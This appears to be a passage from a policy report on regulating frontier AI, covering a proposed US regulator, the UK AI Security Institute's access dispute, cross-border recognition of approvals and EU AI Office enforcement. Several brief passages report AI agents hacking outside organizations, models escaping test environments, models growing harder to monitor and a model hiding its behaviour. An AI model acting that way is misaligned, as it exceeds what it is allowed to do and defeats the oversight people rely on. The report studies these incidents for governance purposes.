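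Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version for AI on July 14. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop.

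Hassabis's body would mostly license releases, but it could also review protocols. It wouldn't need to wait for Congress to increase a $10 million budget, it could pay salaries closer to the industry's, and a White House official couldn't reassign its staff, because they wouldn't be federal employees.

The firms under review would pay the reviewer, which could compromise its independence. The council's proposers, who include former AI advisers at the NSA and NIST, compare this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by requiring public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. The proposers caution that the public governors' own conflicts of interest may still shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

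AI would make this worse in one way, because a frontier AI body might have only six or seven members. Each would pay a large share of its budget and employ many of the people it would want to hire. By contrast, FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and few of them could damage it by withholding cooperation.

The proposed remedy is to divide the work by funding source. Only money from outside the industry would pay for specifying what counts as "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could fund shared testing tools that every evaluator uses. This division seems right for protocol approval, since a developer that influenced the standard would have little need to influence the reviewer. The law would also have to guarantee access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time under nondisclosure agreements.

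But a private regulator can't escape politics entirely. American courts expect a government agency to supervise a private body that exercises regulatory power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI equivalent would also need a supervising agency, run by presidential appointees. The regulator would have early access to every leading model, which would make it one of the world's top targets for spies, according to the proposal for the council. That would give the security agencies a strong reason to get involved in how it operates.

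### AISI inside a British ministry

AISI's legal position is similar to the US center's, although it looks more independent. Ministers narrowed its remit in 2025 without an act of Parliament. Its parent department, DSIT, also wants to attract AI companies to Britain, so it has much the same conflict of interest as Commerce.

AISI is also close to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than the US center does, including on regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. This is the best available evidence that being close to power can help a testing institute.

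Ministers have used their position differently from the White House. AISI kept publishing unflattering results about leading models through 2026, and its directors' November letter to the prime minister was just as blunt. Its staff are also civil servants, whom departments must by law appoint on merit, so removing an official over a past employer would be harder than it was in Washington.

These habits could change with a new minister, and they come from an institute that can't block anything. If AISI could reject an American company's protocol a week before a trade negotiation, ministers would face far more pressure to interfere. That is a good reason to keep approval power at arm's length from ministers, perhaps in the separate regulator that a parliamentary committee has proposed.

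### Capture by industry

A regulator that is independent of the president can still gradually come to serve the firms it oversees, often without any bribery or bad faith. Economists and lawyers call this capture. In a June 2025 presentation, NIST (2025) described the US center as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. A friendly relationship is useful for voluntary testing, but an examiner who has spent years as the industry's contact may find it awkward to start refusing approval.

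People also move between the companies and the institutes. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the expertise to test frontier models is increasingly concentrated in the private sector, so a ban on developers' former staff would exclude many of the best reviewers, including Paul Christiano. Unlike Burns's removal, an actual conflict-of-interest policy would apply to every company equally and set out what a recruit has to do. It could require new staff to sell their shares and stay away from their former employer's protocol for a couple of years.

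The jobs that reviewers hope to get later are harder to deal with. A reviewer who expects to triple their salary at a developer next year has a reason to seem reasonable to developers. A long ban on such jobs would help, but it would also put off the people an institute most needs, unless it paid them much more. Giving two reviewers the same protocol and recording their disagreements would cost less and might catch some of the bias.

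Leaders can have similar ties. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His background doesn't show that he favors those companies, but the accord includes no outside party who could object if he did.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the repeated, cooperative dealings that make regulation work also make capture more likely. They propose adding a public interest group that sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in the negotiations and can take legal action against a firm when the regulator fails to. Secrecy would again be a problem for AI protocols, because few such groups could handle classified test results. Congress or Parliament could have a few outside experts cleared for this role and let them publish an objection whenever they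 think an approval is too lenient.

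## The hold on UK testing in autumn 2026 and review across borders

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped delay GPT-5.6 in June. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report the next day. AISI had no legal right to the models, so the British government could only lobby.

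### The models and the dates

AISI had already missed testing one model. On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for American organizations only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days later.

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the request as covering these models too. The models were already on the market when Politico's story appeared, so AISI could at least test the public versions, with their safeguards in place. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete,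 acknowledged that the institute had not had access to it. OpenAI declined to comment on the request, and it is unclear whether the company withheld anything.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's access was incomplete for at least 40 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1. However, AISI had paused its own highest-risk cyber tests until the end of September, so it probably lost less information than these figures suggest.

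### What each side wanted

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This is a sensible concern for a model that finds unknown software flaws, because whoever gets it first can repair their own systems first.

The concern applies less to AISI than to most partners. AISI normally tests a model through an interface, so the weights stay with the developers, and it reports any vulnerabilities it finds to them. The two governments could also have tested at the same time, as they did in 2024. The official's other reason, "because they're American companies", has little to do with security.

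The official also said that reviewing first had been US policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release. Either the US agencies had finished reviewing Astra by then, or they applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. It had good reason to be careful, because the government had shut down two of its models less than three months earlier. Anthropic seems more likely to be avoiding another fight with its own government than joining a "protectionist" trend among American developers, a fear that Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

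British officials said little in public during the hold. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, meanwhile lobbied the administration.

### The terms of the return

*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the restored access covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

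Narayan confirmed the news on October 12, in a speech that set out no written terms. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

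He was right to be careful, because the announcement did not specify whether US agencies still go first, how long they may take, or whether AISI gets models like Mythos 5.1 that never go on general sale. But the access seems to work in practice. In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which no ordinary customer could have done.

A hold like this would be much more serious for an approver. If British law had required AISI's approval before a model's release in Britain, the White House could have blocked any approval by asking the developer not to submit the model, and the developer would have had to defy one government or the other. Protocol approval is less vulnerable to this than release licensing, since a reviewer can read a developer's framework and question its staff without access to an unreleased model. But a government that can stop a company from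 sharing a model can probably also stop it from sharing sensitive documents about the model.

### How the institutes work together

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding, which is not a treaty, on April 1, 2024. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, agreed that their institutes would develop tests together, share information about models' capabilities and risks, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. AISI had to arrange access to private companies' models with each developer, because an agreement between two governments could not give it a right to see them.

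The institutes went further than the memorandum's minimum when they jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute largely ran its own tests, and they published the results together, which makes the results a useful check on how far two competent testers agree. The new Claude scored nine percentage points above the best comparison model in the American tests of software and AI development (57% against 48%), but led by only two points in the British tests of software engineering (66% against 64%). The institutes had set different tasks, so neither was wrong. But an authority that relied on only one set of results would have formed a different impression of how much the model had improved, depending on which set it used.

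A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name is more accurate, since the members mostly compare methods of measurement.

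They have done this through joint testing exercises:

- The first, in 2024, was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The institutes tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its abilities in several languages.
- In the second, they tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also used an AI model to mark the answers, and found that people still had to check its marking.
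- The third, in 2025, dealt with AI agents that might leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Scores depended partly on settings such as how many attempts an agent got and how much randomness the testers allowed in its answers. Testers also needed to read what the agent had done, because a count of successes could mislead them.

These findings are modest, but they matter if one country is to rely on another's tests. Two institutes can run the same test on the same model and get different scores because of a setting that neither thought worth reporting. Shared software reduces this problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere, already use Inspect, AISI's free tool for running evaluations. But its users still have to decide which tasks are worth setting and what score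 is too dangerous.

### From sharing findings to recognizing approvals

Governments can rely on one another's work to very different degrees.

| Arrangement | What the second country's authority still does |
|---|---|
| Sharing findings | It reads the first authority's results and carries out its own review |
| Joint testing | It helps to plan or run the tests, then draws its own conclusions |
| Relying on another's evidence | It accepts the test results as accurate but decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable |
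| Mutual recognition | It accepts the first authority's approval and does not repeat the review |

AISI and the US center share findings and test jointly. They could easily rely on each other's evidence, and probably already do so informally in some cases. They can't currently have mutual recognition of approvals because neither institute approves anything.

If both countries did have an approver, recognition would need several things that governments can't improvise. Aviation regulators have spent decades working them out.

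### How Europe and America certify aircraft

The United States and the European Union signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008 that came into force in 2011. An aircraft maker applies first to its home regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. The home regulator examines the design in detail and certifies it. The other regulator then issues its own certificate, usually after a much shorter review called validation.

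The length of the second regulator's review depends on what is at stake. For many minor design changes and standard parts, the second regulator accepts the first one's approval without a technical review, which is full mutual recognition. For a new type of aircraft, it relies on most of the home regulator's evidence but does its own review of new technology, areas that have caused safety problems before, and differences between the two sets of rules.

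This works for five reasons, and AI review is behind on all of them.

**Comparable methods.** Aircraft makers on both sides of the Atlantic show compliance through similar analyses, ground tests and flight tests, while AI institutes are still finding out which settings change their test results.

**A common threshold.** American and European rules for large aircraft are very similar, and the regulators list the significant differences so that a reviewer knows where to look. For AI, developers set most of the thresholds, and each writes its own. The one threshold the US government has planned, for covered frontier models, depends on classified tests. Britain might be allowed to see the tests because it is a close intelligence partner, but Kenya presumably would not. No government can responsibly recognize an approval under a standard it isn't allowed to read.

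**Confidentiality.** The second regulator needs to see enough of the file to know what it is accepting, and the manufacturer needs to know that its designs won't reach a competitor. In AI, the sensitive material includes weapons knowledge and working jailbreaks as well as trade secrets. Developers are already cautious about what evaluators may publish. In a parliamentary hearing on November 30, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A foreign authority that received only the redacted version would have little basis for accepting the report's conclusion.

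The aviation agreement is legally binding on both sides, and each regulator operates under a statute. A memorandum between a British ministry and an American center that has no statute of its own is a much weaker basis. The EU AI Office has legal powers, so it could more plausibly join such an agreement, but it would need a partner with similar powers.

Either side in the aviation agreement can stop accepting the other's findings, and each can still ground an aircraft. These powers became important in 2019.

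### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it soon afterward. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

An international panel of regulators, including the FAA and EASA, reported on the certification in October 2019. It found that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked to assess it independently. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without presenting the change clearly to the FAA. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied partly on Boeing, so neither regulator caught Boeing's mistake.

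EASA then relied somewhat less on the FAA. It suspended MAX flights on March 12, 2019, one day before the FAA did. It insisted on reviewing the redesigned aircraft itself, including parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS, and ran its own flight tests. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later. EASA has also examined later Boeing designs more closely itself. The agreement survived, and the two regulators still accept most of each other's routine work.

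The MAX closely parallels the risk in AI, where a developer knows far more than any government reviewer and supplies much of the evidence. If Britain recognized an American approval that depended mainly on a developer's own tests, it would be trusting the developer without having met its staff. Regulators found the fault in the MAX because aircraft crashed and investigators could recover the flight recorders, but an AI protocol might fail without anyone noticing for months, for example if someone slowly stole model weights or a model hid its behavior.

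### One reviewer or many

Developers have a reasonable complaint about duplicated reviews. Each new authority wants documents, staff time and a secure way to test the model, and much of what it requests will repeat what the last one requested. Reviews done one after another also add delay. If US agencies used the full 30 days that the June executive order permits, and AISI then took 18 days, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra, the two reviews would take 48 days. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Asking other reviewers to wait for the US therefore causes more delay than having two reviewers work at the same time.

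A second reviewer also catches mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a protocol. If a second country simply recognizes the first country's approval, the chance of missing the flaw stays at 20%. If it reviews the protocol independently, the chance that both miss the flaw falls to 4%.

Adding reviewers who can each veto a protocol also raises the chance of rejecting a good one. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good protocol, the chance that at least one of two does so is 19%. With ten reviewers, it is 65%. The 10% figure is invented, but the risk rises with each added reviewer whenever their mistakes are independent. Two or three serious reviews are probably worth having, but giving every member of the international network a veto would block many sound protocols.

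Real reviewers aren't fully independent. If they all use Inspect, read the same developer's evidence and recruit from the same few companies, they will tend to miss the same things. A second review adds most when the reviewer does something the first didn't, such as testing in another language or interviewing different staff. EASA does roughly this when it validates an American aircraft.

The American center would be a risky choice as the world's only reviewer. Its staff are capable, but they have been reporting informally to the White House, and officials have stopped the center from publishing most of its assessments. Other governments would struggle to tell whether a favorable finding was a technical judgment or a political one. They would have similar doubts about AISI as the only reviewer, because it answers to British ministers.

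So the best arrangement might resemble the one for aircraft. Authorities would accept each other's test results on routine matters but do their own checks where a failure would be most dangerous, such as on safeguards against biological misuse or the security of the model's weights. Each could withdraw its acceptance, and would publish a reason when it did.

### What a country without frontier developers can demand

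American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the leading models, so most governments have no authority over where developers train them. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is American. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan says that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence itself. He offered this as a reason not to pass a bill on the subject, but it is also a reason Britain cares so much about what other countries build.

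Such a country can still set conditions on what companies sell within its borders, as the European Union does with its AI Act. A large market can demand more than a small one, because a developer may leave a small market rather than submit to its review. Whether a British law would lead developers to withhold new models from Britain is a separate and disputed question.

Governments have other, less risky forms of leverage. As buyers of AI systems, they can turn down a developer that won't show its safety case. They also regulate banks, hospitals and power companies, and can require them to use only models that have passed an outside review. A developer that refused to comply would lose some customers but could still serve the general public, so it would have less reason to withdraw altogether.

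A country can also gain access by being useful. AISI gets access partly because it finds vulnerabilities that developers want fixed, and does so for free. Few countries could afford to copy it, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, and argue that AISI is well placed to be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Smaller institutes can contribute expertise that the big ones lack. For example, Kenyan testers are more likely than American ones to notice that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili.

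Pooling demands would probably help most. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Britain and the European Union are together a market that no American developer would want to lose. If they all asked for the same documents and accepted the same tests, a developer would face one large request instead of six, and the White House would find it harder to hold up all six than AISI alone. But governments that want AI investment might be reluctant to join, and a developer could offer better terms to the first to make a separate deal.

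### The Manchester Compact

The British government hopes to reach agreement on something like this through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan at the United Nations in September and called for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he offered Britain as an "honest broker", with ties to the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he rejected attempts to create a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

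On November 30 Burnham gave more detail. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for what he wants to call the Manchester Compact:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
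- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail is closest to protocol approval. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, which would give them far better access than they would get through an interface. But experts who can check how a developer manages risk can't necessarily order it to do better. None of the four guardrails requires a government to approve a protocol or gives anyone the power to reject one.

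The standards may be more useful. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. If these specify how to run a test, what to report and how much evidence a developer must give, they would supply some of the comparable methods needed for recognition. A common threshold will be harder to agree on, because governments have not yet settled how much risk is too much even within their own countries. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could give smaller governments a competent second opinion on an American or Chinese model.

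Burnham compares the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then put them into national law. The example is encouraging, but in 2008 the main economies already had bank regulators with the legal power to put the new principles into effect. Most G20 members have no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. A government that signed the compact without creating one would be promising independent checks that nobody could force developers to accept.

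The timetable is also slow. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) puts the Manchester summit in November 2027. At the 2026 pace, developers will have released several more generations of models by then. Britain could try to settle three narrower questions with Washington much sooner: which institute tests a new model first, how many days the testing may take, and what happens if it runs late. In September 2026 AISI had no agreed answer to any of them.

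## The EU AI Office: reviewing frameworks with power to enforce

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, probably comes closer than any other public body to approving safety protocols. Developers send it their safety frameworks, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to investigate developers and fine those that break the EU AI Act. But it doesn't approve a framework before the developer uses it.

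### The models and the Code of Practice

The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from abilities at the frontier of AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold or designate other models, for example because of their abilities or number of users.

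The Act describes the duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from developers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text along with a statement by the people who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. They assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

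### How a framework reaches the Office

A developer that has signed the Code and is training a model above the threshold must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and no later than two weeks before releasing the model.

In the framework, the developer defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of ability at which a model becomes more dangerous. The developer describes the safeguards each tier requires and justifies its method for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also estimates when its models will pass the next tier and explains whether anyone outside the company, including a government, influences its release decisions.

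The framework becomes final when it has the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The developer then has to send the Office an unredacted copy. Other documents follow:

| What the developer sends | When the Office must have it |
|---|---|
| Framework, and every update to it | Within five business days of the company's internal approval |
| Report on each model | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
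| Updated report on a model | Within five business days of internal approval, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Final report of the incident | Within 60 days of resolving it |

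The report on a model closely resembles a safety case. The developer must justify why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It attaches the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. A competent reviewer could use this material to find a weak step in the developer's argument, and the Office can ask for more samples.

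The developer reassesses its framework at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or a new ability casts doubt on it. Each update includes a log of what changed and why. Under these rules, the Office would have learned of each of Anthropic's many revisions in 2026 within about a week, but Anthropic would not have had to wait for a reply.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

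### Receiving, assessing and approving

The Office receives these documents automatically and may assess them, but developers don't need its consent to release a model. Under the Code, the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable and goes ahead only if it is. The Office might receive a new framework just one week before release and the model report on release day. It could start an investigation in that time, but could rarely finish it before the public gets the model.

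Europe therefore has only part of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because no regulator approves the rules that developers write. Punishment is also less certain because the framework itself isn't law, although a developer that ignores its framework may well be breaking the Act.

The lack of formal approval is also a disadvantage for developers, because they can't be sure whether their frameworks are adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer could submit its framework, hear nothing, and be fined years later for relying on it.

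The Office has a standard to judge frameworks by, which the US center mostly lacks. The Code's signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework and safeguards that can withstand attack, so the Office could object to an outdated test or a poorly justified risk tier. But each developer sets its own tiers, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

The Office also has to check that the framework it reviews is the one the developer follows. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with regulators in mind but still manages the most serious risks under its Preparedness Framework. If the two diverged, the Office could be reviewing a document that has little effect on what OpenAI does.

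### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The list includes no Chinese developers, although several release very capable open-weight models that Europeans can download.

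A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, but has to show compliance another way. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Act lets the Commission take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta hasn't signed, so the Code's deadlines don't bind it, and the Office may have to ask Meta for things that OpenAI, a signatory, sends automatically. Refusing to sign could therefore bring a company more official questions, which it would have to answer without an agreed template.

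### What the Office can force a developer to do

The Office's powers come from four articles of the Act. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to provide access to a model.

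The EU amended the Act shortly before these powers took effect. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that it postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment kept August 2, 2026 as the start date for enforcement against frontier developers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes final general purpose AI code of practice*, but developers have since replaced most of the leading ones.

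The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before evaluating a model. The Office can then test the model only to check the developer's compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before asking for access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

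Once the Office has grounds for an evaluation, it can get far more access than AISI usually does. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, up to the level the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so the company can't see what the evaluators try. The Office could also require the access needed to fine-tune a model, which AISI often lacks.

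The same regulation contains a power that resembles a halt order. If a model creates an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it has prima facie evidence that the developer has infringed the Act. This condition limits the power, though perhaps not by much for a dangerous model, since failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself an infringement. A developer might argue in court that the Commission can't create such a power in a regulation about how to conduct evaluations and proceedings.

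Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, and let it see the Commission's file on request, while protecting other people's secrets. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had much less protection against the American export-control letter in June.

The Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That makes it easier for the Office to examine filters and other safeguards outside the model.

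Some of the AI Office's evidence may come from people other than the developer. 高 describes three channels that the Commission opened alongside the new powers: one for public complaints, one for businesses that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be especially valuable for judging a safety protocol, because staff know when colleagues have ignored the protocol.

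### The first four months of enforcement

The Office faced its first test in July, before its enforcement powers took effect, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By July 31, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

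The Office sent its first formal requests for information, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

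In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

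These are the questions a protocol reviewer should ask. But by early December, the Office had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. Four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court, though a developer can release several models in that time.

A gap in the law may also limit the investigation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and so whether it applies to these incidents. Under the Code, signatories manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and signing it doesn't extend the Act. If the law applies only once a model is on the market, the Office has little power over one that a developer uses internally for months, even if that model does much of the company's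 research.

### Access to unreleased models

The Office does not seem to get new models as early as AISI does. AISI regularly tests models before release, whereas signatories of the Code promise to give the Office documents about a model but not routine access to it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. However, the conditions in Article 92 suit an investigation better than a test of every new model, and a developer could contest a demand for access to an unreleased model.

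Anthropic's Mythos models show how far behind the EU has been. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the first one with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the Office had its powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the Commission access to one of its new models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But it presented this as help with defending European institutions and infrastructure, which is different from submitting the model for review.

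ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AISI had been attacking the safeguards of Mythos 5's sister model, Fable 5, before either model came out. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and Anthropic was not responsible for the whole delay, since US export controls in June kept most foreigners from using Mythos 5. Still, the EU got access later than AISI despite having a stronger legal position.

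Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier companies (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The teams could learn about a new model months before its release. They would need a clear right to be there, and the Office would have to find people to staff them.

### The shortage of experts

A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 working on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no law to enforce.

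A year earlier, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 people. They wanted the Commission to recruit as AISI does, by approaching people directly, hiring much faster and paying technical staff well above normal government rates. They warned that otherwise many of the best candidates would go to AISI. They also complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the Office's work.

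The Commission has responded to some of this. It proposed 38 more enforcement posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the safety team, that team would have 76 people. In November, the Office briefed an advisory forum on new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so someone on its staff is now following frontier AI development.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, either directly from the Act's scientific panel or from a list it draws up after an open call. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible but may rule out some of the people who know frontier models best.

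Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues that such a small staff should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. This seems right, because a team of 38 could closely read the frameworks of 5 to 15 companies, but not a separate report, with updates, for each of hundreds of models. If the Commission keeps the current threshold, the Office may have to choose which reports to read.

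### Industry's influence on the standard

Developers commented on several drafts of the Code that the Office now uses to judge them. When the Code came out, Benifei said that "model providers obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for failing to uphold it (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). The drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but considered their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

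Consulting developers was reasonable, since a code that none of them signed would have been of little use. But developers still have influence after the drafting, through a taskforce that signatories have set up to help apply the Code consistently. The Office chairs the taskforce, but the companies can regularly use it to argue for lenient readings.

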